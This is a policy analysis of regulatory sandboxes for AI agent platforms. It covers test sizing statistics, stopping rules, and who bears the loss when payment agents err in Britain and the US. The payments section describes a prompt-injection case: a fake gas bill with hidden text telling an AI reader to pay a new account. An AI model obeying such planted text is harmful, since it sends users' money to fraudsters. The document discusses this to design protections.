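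Cruz argues that agencies wrote many of their rules before anyone imagined the products those rules now block, and that the United States will fall behind China if developers have to wait for every agency to update its rules. His supporters add that this is not a blanket exemption, because the company would have to name the rule it wants waived, describe the risks to health, safety and consumers, and explain how it would reduce them. Congress would also learn which old rules cause the most trouble.

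Critics see the bill as broad deregulation with a modest name. Public Citizen objected that companies could avoid rules that protect the public, and that Americans would become the test subjects. The bill is indeed broad, since it is not limited to one industry or to small firms.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a waiver under the bill would still be a test. A waiver could last ten years, which is far longer than a regulator needs to find out whether a product works, and by then the product could have tens of millions of users. The FCA's tests last about six months. On appeal, an office whose main task is promoting technology could also overrule the agency that knows why a rule exists. Utah's law avoids this by requiring the agency's consent. With a short time limit, a cap on customers and no override, the bill would be much more like the sandboxes its sponsor cites.

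The bill's supporters are right that a published waiver for a named rule is easier to scrutinise than an agency quietly not enforcing it. But the bill would do little about the platforms that are hardest to reach, because the owner of a social platform for agents has no waiver to request if no federal rule stops the platform from opening.

### Making entry compulsory

A government could instead require every agent platform to enter supervised testing once it passes a set number of users. Careless firms above that threshold would then have to enter along with careful ones, which would end the selection problem among platforms of that size. The regulator would also focus on platforms as they grow, which is when MaNaDr's short consultations reached a harmful scale.

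The EU already has a roughly similar law. An online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it creates, reduce them and pay for an independent audit. The July amendments give the Commission power to supervise AI systems that are part of such platforms, using those assessments and audits as the starting point. But 45 million users is about a tenth of the EU's population. A law meant to catch harm before a product spreads would need a threshold of perhaps 10,000 or 50,000 users.

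No regulator could bring this in through guidance. It would take a statute containing at least the following:

- **A definition of a user.** One person may run 50 agents, so the count should be of people. It should arguably include those who deal with a platform's agents without having joined, such as the sellers they haggle with.
- **A duty to give notice early.** The regulator needs time to prepare before a platform reaches the threshold.
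- **Power to hold a platform at its current size.** Recalling a product that thousands of people rely on is a drastic step, and a regulator will hesitate to take it. Pausing new sign-ups is easier to justify.
- **Access and penalties.** The AI Office can now demand information, inspect premises and impose fines, including fines that mount up until a firm complies. A compulsory sandbox would need similar powers.
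- **A way out.** Without a time limit and a right of appeal, a slow regulator could keep a firm in testing indefinitely.

The statute would also have to apply to foreign firms. A single EU country would probably struggle to do this, because EU law generally leaves the supervision of an online service to the country where its provider is established.

Timing would be hardest for small firms. Under the FCA's published timetable, the first sift, the panel's decision and the preparation take 14 to 19 weeks. A start-up that doubles its users every month would have nine to 21 times as many by the end. If the threshold were 10,000 users, it would have to give notice at around 500 to be sure of a place in time, or stop growing while it waited. Many start-ups would be looking for investors at that point, and some would sell to a larger company or stay just below the threshold.

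A large company that adds agents to an app with millions of users passes the threshold on the first day, so the law would have to make it test before launch. Because the largest firms can afford lawyers and wait out the delay, imposing the same duties on every firm would favour them, even though their mistakes would reach the most people. The regulator could offset this by charging small firms nothing, as AI Act sandboxes generally do, and by requiring less of them until they grow.

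A compulsory sandbox would also need enough staff to review every platform, because it could not turn any away. The FCA's voluntary sandbox admitted about 23 firms a year. An understaffed regulator would either delay safe products or approve dangerous ones after a cursory review, and customers might read that approval as a guarantee.

Payment platforms hardly need compulsory entry, because most must already obtain a licence or find a partner that has one. Compulsory entry is easier to justify for commerce and social platforms, where the regulator has no other power over them. Even there, it would be cheaper to start by requiring platforms above a low threshold to register and report a few measurements. The regulator could then order a supervised test if the figures looked bad or the platform was growing unusually fast. This approach would depend on choosing measurements that reveal harm and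 on firms reporting them honestly, but it would let a small regulator concentrate on the few platforms that most needed a test.

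## Setting the size, limits and stopping rules of a test

Every sandbox test needs a limit on how many people may use the platform, a limit on how much they can lose, and rules for when to stop. The number of users matters most for catching harm, because a harm that occurs in one use in 2,000 will probably not appear in a few hundred uses. Simple arithmetic gives the minimum useful size for a test, and several features of agent platforms increase it.

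### What a test without harm can rule out

Suppose an agent harms its user in a fraction p of uses, where a use is one completed task, such as paying a bill. The chance that one use does no harm is 1 − p. If the uses are independent, the chance that n of them in a row do no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest harm rate that is still plausible after a clean test, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

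Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, so p is very close to 3/n when p is small. If the true rate were higher than this, the chance of a clean test would be less than 5%.

| Uses without harm | Highest plausible harm rate | Cases in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

These are upper limits, not estimates, and the true rate may be zero. But after 250 clean uses, the number in the first phase of Doctronic's pilot, a regulator cannot rule out thousands of cases in the first million uses of a wider launch.

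A harm that occurs in one of every 2,000 uses has a 61% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000 uses, yet it would cause about 500 cases in a million uses. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 6,000 uses. Because a single case can easily be dismissed as bad luck, testers may want to see at least three, and a 95% chance of that requires about 12,600 uses.

### Unreported harms, shared mistakes and pairs of agents

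The calculation is valid only if people notice and report every harm. If they report only one harm in ten, the limit becomes 3/(0.1n). For 10,000 uses, it rises from 0.03% to 0.3%, the same as for 1,000 uses with perfect reporting.

The reporting rate is usually unknown, but it can be measured. With the firm's agreement, a regulator could plant 50 small overcharges, refund them later and count how many users complain. If five do, the reporting rate is about 10%, although with so few cases it could be between 3% and 22%.

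The uses may not be independent either. Agents built on the same AI model tend to make the same mistakes, so if one misreads a certain style of invoice, the others probably will too. The regulator may learn little more from a hundred payments to firms that use that style than from one. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of uses in each cluster and r is the correlation between results within a cluster. The correlation is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the uses in a cluster always succeed or fail together.

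If a test has 10,000 uses in clusters of 100 and r is 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The test then counts as about 920 independent uses, and the limit rises to 0.33%. If people also report only one harm in ten, the limit rises to 3.3%, more than a hundred times the figure in the table. In the worst case, every agent runs on the same model and the whole test is one cluster. With r still at 0.1, the 10,000 uses would then count as about ten.

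The formula was developed for estimating averages, so it is only a rough guide for a test that finds no harm, and nobody knows r in advance. But it shows why a thousand uses spread over different tasks, sellers and model versions may reveal more than 10,000 similar ones.

Other harms arise between agents, for example when two of them bid against each other without limit. These harms grow with the number of pairs among n agents, n(n − 1)/2, so a hundredfold increase in agents multiplies the expected harm by about 10,000. A test with 1,000 agents has 499,500 possible pairs, and a platform with 100,000 agents has about 5 billion. If one pair in ten million produces a harmful exchange, the test has about a 5% chance of showing one, but the full platform would produce around 500.

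This assumes that every agent can meet every other. If each agent deals with only 20 others, the number of pairs grows in proportion to the number of agents, so limiting an agent's contacts makes a small test more informative about a large platform. The firm should report how many different pairs of agents dealt with each other.

Some harms, such as organised fraud or the rushed consultations at MaNaDr, depend on the platform's size in a way that counting uses or pairs cannot capture. The regulator can hire security testers to imitate fraudsters during the test, but it mostly has to keep measuring these harms as the platform grows.

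### What drug trials miss

Drug trials have faced these limits for decades. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) is an international guideline on how many people should take a drug before approval if it is for long-term use against non-life-threatening conditions. The expected total is about 1,500 people, with 300 to 600 usually treated for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the guideline puts the true one-year rate at no more than 3%, which is the 3/n rule. Under the guideline, trials are not expected to characterise reactions that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

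The number of people who take a medicine before it is approved varies widely. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) examined 498 medicines approved in the EU from 2011 to 2023. The median was 333 people for rare-disease medicines and 1,787 for the rest. A harm that appeared in none of those people could still affect up to 0.9% of patients taking a rare-disease medicine and 0.17% of patients taking one of the others.

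Many harms do emerge later. Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years, and found new safety problems with 32% of them (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). The 123 safety events were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and 59 public safety notices. Downing and colleagues also observed that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist.

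*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early on limited evidence. Of these, 36 (69%) later needed a safety action, and the first came after a median of 2.2 years. Most of the actions were new warnings, and the FDA withdrew only two of the drugs for safety reasons.

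The drugs' makers had to run further studies after approval. Of the 13 drugs whose studies had to include safety analyses, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for the analyses where it already suspected a problem, but the difference could also arise because regulators find more harm when they look for it.

A test of agents has an advantage over a drug trial because uses build up quickly. If 300 users' agents each make five payments a week, a six-month test produces 39,000 payments, all of them logged. But a firm may replace the model behind its agents every few months, while a drug stays the same after approval. An agent's effects may also depend on how many other agents are in use, which is seldom true of a patient's reaction to a drug.

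### Choosing limits and computing the greatest loss

The greatest direct loss is the number of users multiplied by the most that each can lose before somebody stops the agents. Suppose a six-month test has 300 users and the software blocks spending above £100 a day for each. If the firm needs up to three days to notice a fault and shut the agents down, the greatest loss is 300 × £100 × 3 = £90,000. If nobody notices until the test ends, it is about £5.5 million. A cap of £500 per user for the entire test limits the loss to £150,000, however slow the firm is. A regulator should therefore require a total cap per user as well as a daily one, and insurance or capital to cover the greatest loss those caps allow.

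The sum leaves out indirect harm. For example, a tenant whose rent money has gone to a fraudster may lose more than the rent. Where the main danger is to privacy, the regulator can calculate how many people a fault could affect instead of how much money could be lost. If 500 users' agents can each write to 20 people, a fault could send private information to 10,000 people.

For the same £150,000, the regulator could admit 3,000 users with £50 each instead of 300 with £500. If no users were harmed, the test would then rule out harm to more than 0.1% of users, counting each user once, rather than 1%. Admitting more users with less money each is usually better, but it makes the test less realistic, because a £50 account attracts few criminals and its owner may pay little attention to it. The regulator could compromise by giving most users the low cap and a small group a realistic one.

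The length of the test should depend on how long the expected harms take to show. For example, a subscription the agent failed to cancel may go unnoticed until it renews a year later. The drug guideline similarly calls for 100 patients over a full year because some reactions appear only after long use. If a year is too long to delay a launch, the firm can follow the first users for a year while the platform grows slowly.

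Each kind of action the agents may take also needs its own count. If 1,000 uses include only 40 refunds and none of them causes harm, the true harm rate for refunds could still be as high as about 7%. It makes sense to begin with a few actions that the firm can undo and to add others one at a time, because adding them all at once would leave too few uses of each to judge.

### Australia's fixed caps

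Australia wrote its limits into law and applied the same ones to every firm. The sandbox that the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) opened in 2016 allowed each firm up to 100 retail clients, 12 months and A$5 million in total exposure, according to Banking Day's *ASIC gets a bigger sandbox*. The version that replaced it in September 2020 allows 24 months and limits the amount of money involved instead of the number of clients.

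ASIC's *INFO 248 Enhanced regulatory sandbox* explains the current rules. A retail client may commit no more than A$10,000 to certain products, such as listed shares. All clients together may commit no more than A$5 million, including commitments to the firm's related companies and in any earlier tests. A firm that exceeds a cap loses its exemption from licensing. Firms must also have a way to compensate clients, usually insurance of at least A$1 million, and keep this arrangement in place for 12 months after the test.

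A A$5 million cap on total exposure stops a firm from multiplying its exposure by setting up a second company. But it allows very different tests, such as one with 500 clients at A$10,000 each or one with 50,000 at A$100. If every client lost everything, the minimum insurance would cover only a fifth of the total. The cap can also understate what clients stand to lose, because for home insurance it counts only the premiums they pay. Someone who follows bad automated advice and buys the wrong A$500 policy counts as A$500 of exposure but could end up with an uninsured house.

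The caps limited losses, but the regulator learned little from the tests. No one was responsible for the second of the four conditions, that somebody notices. The Australian Treasury's *Independent Review of the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) found that firms had no duty to report on their tests. ASIC asked for progress reports anyway and received none. Of the 19 firms it had admitted from 103 applicants, 16 had left, and 12 of those no longer seemed to be operating. ASIC did not track what happened to them, so nobody can say whether any closed because its product harmed people.

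Some stakeholders also complained that the uniform caps were too tight for certain businesses. The Australian Treasury's *Government response to the Independent Review of the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox* (September 2026) accepts the case for flexibility. The government plans to repeal the sandbox law so that ASIC can design a replacement. Flexible caps would suit agent platforms better, since an agent that pays rent needs a different limit from one that books restaurants. The replacement will also need the reporting duty that the old law lacked.

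### Counting harm in Utah's legal services sandbox

Utah has a separate sandbox for legal services, which the state's Supreme Court opened in 2020. It allows companies with non-lawyer owners, and trained non-lawyers, to provide legal help. It is useful here because, unlike most financial sandboxes, it has published a definition of harm and a count of harms for a known number of services.

The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Sandbox Complaint Form* lists three harms to clients: getting an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result, failing to exercise a legal right through ignorance or bad advice, and buying an unnecessary or inappropriate service. All three describe what happened to the client, which leaves less room for argument than a word like "unfair". A platform could easily adapt the list. For a shopping agent, the third harm would be a purchase the user did not want or need.

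By January 2024, firms in Utah's legal sandbox had provided 76,216 services, and the sandbox's office had received 14 complaints, nine of them about one of the defined harms. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports this as one harm complaint per 8,468 services. It also reports one complaint of any kind per 4,011 services, but 14 complaints would be one per 5,444. Regulators should publish the counts as well as the ratios so that readers can catch such errors.

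The rate of harm complaints appears to have fallen. Above the Law's *Legal Reforms In Utah & Arizona Made Law Better* (2022) reported one harm complaint per 3,892 services in June 2022. Between then and January 2024, the firms provided about 52,900 more services and harm complaints rose by three, or one per 17,600 services. Complaint data alone cannot show whether the services became safer, the mix of work changed, or clients became less likely to complain.

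Clients often cannot tell when a legal service was bad. For most of the sandbox's first 18 months, the most common service was end-of-life planning, which typically includes wills. A mistake in a will tends to surface after the client has died and can no longer complain. If clients reported one harm in ten, the true rate would be about one harm in 850 services, and if they reported one in 100, it would be about one in 85.

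The office also audited the quality of services three times and found no material or substantial harm. This is reassuring, but the audits covered few firms. A random sample would provide stronger evidence. If independent lawyers checked 300 randomly chosen services and found no harm, the rate of harm would probably be below 1%. That limit is much higher than one in 8,468, but it would be based on evidence of harm rather than on complaints.

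Cornett and colleagues also point out that nobody systematically collects equivalent data on ordinary lawyers, so there is no baseline. If a harm also happens without agents, such as buying the wrong size of shoe, the test needs a large comparison group to provide that baseline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the harm rate from 1% to 2%, the regulator needs about 2,300 users in each group.

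All this takes staff. A committee advising the Utah Supreme Court (2026) reported in February that relying on complaints and data tracking to find harm had consumed a lot of resources. IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation*, a summary from the research institute assessing the scheme, notes that the scheme's public reporting has become less detailed. Monitoring agent platforms can take less staff time, because software can compare each user's instruction with what the agent did and pass mismatches to a human reviewer.

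### Writing the stopping rules first

By the time a harm appears, the firm has spent money on its launch and the case officer may have spent months helping the firm. Both will be tempted to treat the harm as an exception. That is harder to do if they agreed on a stopping rule before the first user joined.

Many sandboxes have the power to stop a test but no rule for when to use it. Under a Utah statute, for example, the office that runs the state's general business sandbox may remove a firm immediately if the office has evidence of significant harm to a consumer. This power is useful, but because it is discretionary, the office must decide whether to use it after harm has emerged, when it is hardest to decide well. The state's newer contract with Nolla is better because a severe harm automatically restores doctors' review of every prescription.

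A written plan should contain at least four triggers:

- **One severe harm.** The agents stop at once, whatever the statistics, until someone outside the firm has found the cause.
- **Too many lesser harms.** The plan gives a number of harmed users at which the firm closes sign-ups and suspends the agents.
- **Missing information.** Sign-ups pause if a report is late or logs are incomplete, because otherwise a firm could avoid the second trigger by not counting.
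- **A breached limit.** If an agent spends more than its cap, the safeguard has failed even if nobody lost money.

Firms have a reason to hide harms if reporting them can end the test, so the regulator should read the logs directly and treat concealment more severely than harm. A good product may also reach the number of harms that stops the test by chance, and the plan should state how likely that is.

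Stopping a test can do harm if it leaves a tenant's rent payment half arranged. The firm should rehearse a shutdown before the test begins and have people ready to finish urgent tasks by hand.

### A plan that grows tenfold at each stage

A hypothetical start-up is testing agents that order groceries. The software limits each user's spending to £50 a week, and each stage of the test lasts eight weeks. A user counts as harmed if the agent's mistakes cost them more than £20, even if the firm refunds the money. Harm is severe if it needs medical treatment, for instance because the agent ordered food containing an allergen that the user had listed. The regulator will accept lesser harm to at most one user in 1,000 during a stage.

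| Stage | User cap | Greatest loss in a week | Move up if harmed users number | Fix and repeat | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | £5,000 | 0–1 | – | 2 or more |
| 2 | 1,000 | £50,000 | 0–1 | 2–3 | 4 or more |
| 3 | 10,000 | £500,000 | 0–4 | 5–15 | 16 or more |

If the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, the chance of reaching the stopping number is below 5% at every stage. The first two stages are likely to stop only a product that far exceeds this rate. A product that harms two users in 1,000, twice the acceptable rate, has an 84% chance of being stopped in stage three but only a 14% chance in stage two. Stage three is also the first that can show the product meets the target, since four harmed users in 10,000 imply a rate of at most 0.9 in 1,000.

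These numbers are valid only if the firm finds every harmed user. If it finds only half, a product should move up from stage three with at most one known case, and the test should stop at ten. Repeats should also be limited, because a product that harms five users in 1,000 has a 4% chance of passing stage two at the first attempt but a 34% chance of passing at least once in ten. Two repeats, each with new users and after a real fix, would be a reasonable maximum.

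Because agents share a model, a test with 10,000 users on one version tests only that version. Each stage should include at least one model update, and the firm should give every new version to 100 users before the rest.

When a regulator decides how much a test can grow between stages, it is also deciding how many people it is prepared to see harmed. If no one is harmed in a stage with n users, the highest plausible rate of harm is 3/n. With tenfold growth, up to 30 people could therefore be harmed in the next stage, however large the platform has become. If the number of users only doubled, the figure would be six.

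Overcharging 30 people by £25 each is acceptable for the sake of faster growth, but putting 30 people in hospital is not. The firm can reduce the number harmed by admitting users gradually. At the same rate of harm, about three of the first n users would be harmed, and if the firm found them within days, it could stop before most of the others had joined.

If the agents also negotiate with one another, ten times as many users means about 100 times as many pairs of agents. To keep the increase in pairs to tenfold, the platform should roughly triple its users at each stage, going from 1,000 to 3,200 and then to 10,000.

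## Testing agents that make payments

A spending cap protects a user only if something outside the agent enforces it. Where a cap can be enforced depends on the payment's route from the user's instruction to the payee's account. That route also largely determines who bears the loss when the agent makes a mistake, though the law is unclear about who bears it when a fraudster deceives an agent instead of a person. Regulators in Britain and Hong Kong have set up tests that include payment agents, but neither has yet published figures on how often the payments go wrong.

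### One gas bill, step by step

A user gives a payment agent a mandate, an instruction that sets out what it may do. "Pay my gas bill when it arrives, up to £150" is a tight mandate. "Keep the household running" is a loose one, and in a dispute nobody could say exactly which payments it covered. Specialists who met in London in June expected agents to become more conversational and mandates to become vaguer, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026). Even a clear limit can cause trouble. In one of their examples, an agent with a £200 limit finds the right product for £202.

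The agent also needs a credential, the means of moving the money. It could hold any of these:

- Her bank password, which lets it do almost anything she can do, including adding new payees.
- Her card number, which works at any shop that accepts the card.
- A token, a substitute card number that the card network can restrict to one agent, one merchant or one amount.
- A permission that she sets up at her bank for a series of payments to one payee, with a ceiling. These are the variable recurring payments that firms once tried out in the FCA's sandbox.
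- The key to a cryptocurrency wallet. Anyone who has the key can usually spend everything in the wallet.

The card network or the bank refuses a payment above the limit when an agent pays with a token or a bank permission, even if the agent has been tricked into attempting the payment. If the agent uses a password or an ordinary card number instead, the limit exists only in its instructions.

When the bill arrives, the agent starts the payment by sending the bank an order with the payee, the amount and a reference. The bank then has to authenticate the order by checking that it comes from its customer. British and EU rules usually require two separate proofs, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that these rules assume a human is starting the payment. If the user gives her fingerprint every month, she is approving each payment herself and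 the agent only fills in the form. If she gives it once, when she sets up the permission, the bank can later confirm that an order came through the right firm, but not that the agent interpreted the bill correctly.

The next stage is settlement, when the money moves. A British bank transfer normally arrives within seconds, and the sender cannot reverse it. A card payment takes longer to settle, and the card network has a process for reversing it. Many of the newer agent payment systems use stablecoins, and no bank can reverse a completed stablecoin transfer.

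If something goes wrong, the last step is a dispute. The bank has a record of the order it received, but checking whether the agent did what it was told also requires records of what the user asked for and what the agent read. Often only the agent's provider has those.

### Who bears the loss in Britain

Under British law, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer bears at most £35 unless she was fraudulent or grossly negligent. A customer who authorised the payment usually loses the money unless another protection applies. The EU's rules on unauthorised payments are similar, with a limit of €50.

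When an agent makes a payment, someone must work out whether it exceeded its authority before deciding who is liable. Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026) identifies three sets of rules that interact in these cases, covering how a customer consents, the customer's duty to keep to the bank's terms, and liability for unauthorised payments.

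If an agent misreads a £64 bill and tries to pay £640, a £150 limit set at the bank would block the payment. If the user had set that limit only with the agent, the bank could argue that it received a valid order through a route she had approved. She might still have a claim against the agent's provider for performing the service badly, but that is slower than a bank refund and worth nothing if the provider is insolvent.

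A manipulated agent is a harder case. A fraudster might send an email that looks like a gas bill, with hidden text telling any AI that reads it to use a new account number, and the agent might obey. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers tricked into making a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000. But the scheme applies when a fraudster manipulates or deceives a *consumer*, and this user never saw the email, so a bank could argue that nobody deceived her. The Financial Ombudsman might well reject that argument, but the firm running a test should not make its customers bring a complaint to find out.

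When an agent pays a fake merchant, the user's protection depends on the payment method. If the fake shop fooled both the user and the agent, the reimbursement scheme should cover a bank transfer. A card payment can be reversed through the card network, and for most credit card purchases between £100 and £30,000, the lender shares liability with the seller. A stablecoin payment from a wallet the user controls usually has none of these protections.

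An agent can overspend even when no individual payment is fraudulent or mistaken. An agent told to find a rare part for an old boiler might pay for a dozen searches, deposits and deliveries, all within its mandate. The user would normally have to pay the bill. Participants in Clifford Chance's round table expected lawsuits soon, including some about agents that run up large bills while doing what their users asked.

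| What goes wrong with a bank payment | Likely position in Britain | Likely position in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads a bill but stays within its limits | User, with a possible claim against the provider | Same |
| Agent exceeds a limit recorded at the bank | Bank refunds, then may recover from the firm that started the payment | Bank, if it failed to apply its own limit |
| Agent exceeds a limit that only the provider knew about | Disputed | Probably the user |
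| Fraudster manipulates the agent | Disputed | Disputed, but the user has a good argument |
| False merchant deceives user and agent | Banks, under the reimbursement scheme | Usually the user |
| Many permitted payments add up to too much | User | User |

In a July speech reported by Pinsent Masons, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey raised the underlying problem of who is responsible for an agent's actions. A human agent who exceeds their authority becomes legally responsible for what happens, but software cannot. If the user is then liable for everything the agent does, Bailey warned, people may have to restrict their agents in ways that go against the direction of AI development.

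The government may change the law. HM Treasury's July 2026 consultation, *Modernising payment services regulation*, accepts that the present rules "may not fully facilitate the use of agentic AI" and asks whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The FCA also plans a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

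### Whether an agent's payment is authorised in the US

Under Regulation E, the US federal rule on electronic transfers, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. A customer who quickly reports a stolen card or password usually loses no more than $50.

The definition makes an exception for anyone to whom the consumer gave the means of access to the account. That person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary applies this exception to a relative or co-worker who takes more than the consumer allowed, and the consumer bears the full loss.

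A user probably cannot make her bank pay when an AI agent misreads a bill or ignores an instruction. It is not obvious that the exception covers the agent itself, because a "person" in the regulation is a human being or an organisation. But if the person is the company that runs the agent, the exception applies because the user gave that company access. If the agent is only a tool, like a banking app, the user started the transfer herself, so it was never unauthorised.

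The customer has a much stronger argument if a fraudster took control of the agent. She gave access to the company, not the fraudster, and the commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised when a thief obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. The bank would reply that the order came through a channel she had opened, from software working as she had set it up. Until courts decide such cases, either side could reasonably litigate.

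Under the exception, the user's exposure lasts until she notifies the bank, so an American test should give her a single button that both cuts off the agent's access and sends that notice.

### The tests now running

The FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* is the best-known current programme that includes payment agents. The FCA selected 21 organisations from 199 applicants for the second cohort, which has access from 13 July to 31 December 2026. It lists safer payments and commerce by agents as one of the cohort's five themes, alongside fraud detection, AI governance, financial inclusion and compliance. The payment firm TrueLayer, however, said the cohort focused particularly on agentic payments.

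The programme gives participants computing power, AI tools, expert advice, and synthetic and curated data in a secure online workspace, but no real customers. Anthropic supplies its Claude models. The FCA describes the participants as being at the discovery and experiment stage. They can test whether an agent reads thousands of invoices correctly, keeps to a cap or resists known forms of manipulation, but they cannot find out whether real users understand the mandates they set or how a bank would handle a disputed payment.

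TrueLayer, which lets people pay merchants directly from their bank accounts, is testing how agents can start and complete such payments. The company describes a working prototype in which a person stays involved in the purchase, and also demonstrates a recurring mandate for later purchases (Russell, 2026, *TrueLayer selected for FCA's Supercharged Sandbox to test agentic payments*). The mandate is more interesting for a regulator because the user may be much less attentive by the tenth payment than at the first. TrueLayer serves almost 30 million people and is already building agent payments with several large merchants outside the sandbox, which a licensed firm can do without waiting for a synthetic test to end.

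AI Live Testing, a separate FCA programme, involves real customers. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* sets out three phases. The firm and the FCA first discuss the system and its main risks. They then agree on how to measure those risks, with help from Advai, a British company that tests AI systems. Finally, the firm runs and monitors the system in the market, and the firm and the FCA evaluate the results together. The FCA can offer guidance or waivers and can end a firm's participation at any time.

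The second cohort has eight firms, including Barclays, UBS and the payment company GoCardless. The FCA (2026) lists agentic payments among the products they are testing but does not say which firm is testing which product. Testing began in April and should finish by the end of the year. The FCA first planned to publish its evaluation in late 2026 but now expects to do so in the first quarter of 2027.

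AI Live Testing is weaker supervision than its name may suggest. The FCA states that the programme is neither a supervisory nor an enforcement function, and that it will not certify an AI model as fit for use. Under the programme's terms, the FCA "may ask" firms for monitoring information, whereas Doctronic had to send Utah a report every month. Participants' ordinary duties to the FCA still apply, so customers have some protection. But a case officer who receives only what a firm chooses to monitor may miss harm.

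Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, has promised a new relationship with firms that test AI. PYMNTS's *UK Regulator FCA Launches Supervised AI Trials for Banks* quotes him as saying that the FCA would be concerned about "egregious failures that are not dealt with", and would not pursue firms for everything that goes wrong. This approach should encourage firms to admit mistakes, but it would work better if they had a duty to report them, because a firm that keeps quiet about a small failure currently risks little.

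In Hong Kong, four financial regulators selected 36 uses of AI from nearly 100 proposals for the first cohort of their GenA.I. Sandbox++, which concentrates on agents. HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++* announced in August that 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners would take part. The processes they will test include payments, account opening and insurance claims. Some pilots will also examine whether one AI system can oversee another. Technical trials were to start later in 2026 on a platform run by Cyberport, a government-backed technology centre. The announcement does not mention real customers.

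Mastercard's demonstration in India used real cards but simulated merchants. This is a sensible way to check that a card issuer recognises an agent and approves its payment. But simulated merchants do not send the wrong goods, refuse refunds or turn out to be fraudulent, so the demonstration could not test most of what happens after payment.

| Test | Real customers? | Who takes part | Published results on agent payments |
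|---|---|---|---|
| FCA Supercharged Sandbox, second cohort | No | 21 organisations, many of them small | None yet |
| FCA AI Live Testing, second cohort | Yes | Eight firms, mostly established | Due in early 2027 |
| Hong Kong GenA.I. Sandbox++ | Not announced | 30 financial institutions with 27 technology partners | None yet |
| Mastercard in India | Real cards, simulated merchants | Card network and its partners | A demonstration, with no harm rate |

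The FCA's recent report on good and poor practice comes closest to a finding. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that, according to the FCA, agents need clear limits to protect consumers. That is good advice, but a regulator setting a cap also needs to know how often agents try to exceed it.

### Who is inside and who is outside

Most participants in the tests with the greatest regulatory involvement already have licences. MPFA's *List of selected participants for the first cohort of the GenA.I. Sandbox++* (2026) consists of banks, insurers, securities firms and pension trustees, with technology companies as their partners. AI Live Testing normally expects participants to hold any permission they need. The Supercharged Sandbox is more open to young companies, but its tests don't involve customers. A small firm that wants to test a payment agent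 with the public is therefore likely to find the FCA's ordinary regulatory sandbox more useful. The FCA (2026) reports that around 70% of applications to that sandbox come from firms no more than two years old.

Much of the new machinery for agent payments lies outside all these programmes. It consists largely of protocols, published rules for the messages that programs exchange. Clifford Chance counted four major ones, all from the previous year, which do different parts of the job:

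- **x402** lets a website answer an agent's request with a price. The agent pays, usually in stablecoins, and the site then supplies the data or service.
- **AP2**, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google launched, creates signed records of what a user has authorised, so that a merchant or bank can check them.
- **ACP**, the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, lets an agent complete a merchant's checkout.
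- **MPP**, the Machine Payments Protocol, lets programs pay one another for services.

The protocols can work together. In a demonstration described at the round table, an agent used AP2 to find a service and x402 to start the payment.

Open protocols for agent payments have attracted more attention than lasting use. x402 has reportedly handled over 150 million transactions, but its volumes had fallen considerably by June, raising doubts about whether the early traffic came from real demand or from rewards for using the system. OpenAI has withdrawn its instant checkout pilot, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT. According to Clifford Chance, closed systems in which one company controls most of the process were doing better commercially, partly because merchants have little reason to adopt a protocol before many agents use it, and agents have little use for a protocol that few merchants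 accept.

The fall in x402 volumes means regulators have less reason to hurry, but they still have reason to pay attention to wallets. It also makes the 150 million transactions poor evidence of safety. If programs made many of them to collect rewards, regulators can learn little from them about how safely an agent would handle someone's rent.

A regulator has to admit to its sandbox a firm that offers a service using a protocol, because the protocol itself has no customers, capital or managers. With some wallets there may be no such firm between the agent and the payee, so nobody can enforce a cap or refund a mistake. Clifford Chance's participants worried that regulators would then put the whole burden on the banks and payment firms within their reach, as the participants felt regulators had done with fraud involving cryptoassets.

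The FCA is trying to clarify the boundary of what it regulates. FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that calling itself a technology provider does not exempt a company from needing a licence. The FCA also tells firms that receive payments to consider whether they should accept orders from an agent or money from a wallet that an agent controls. In July, after a review of AI in retail finance, the FCA promised to examine its regulatory perimeter within three to six months, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026). The EU's incoming payment rules will make some suppliers directly liable for certain losses if they fail to support customer authentication.

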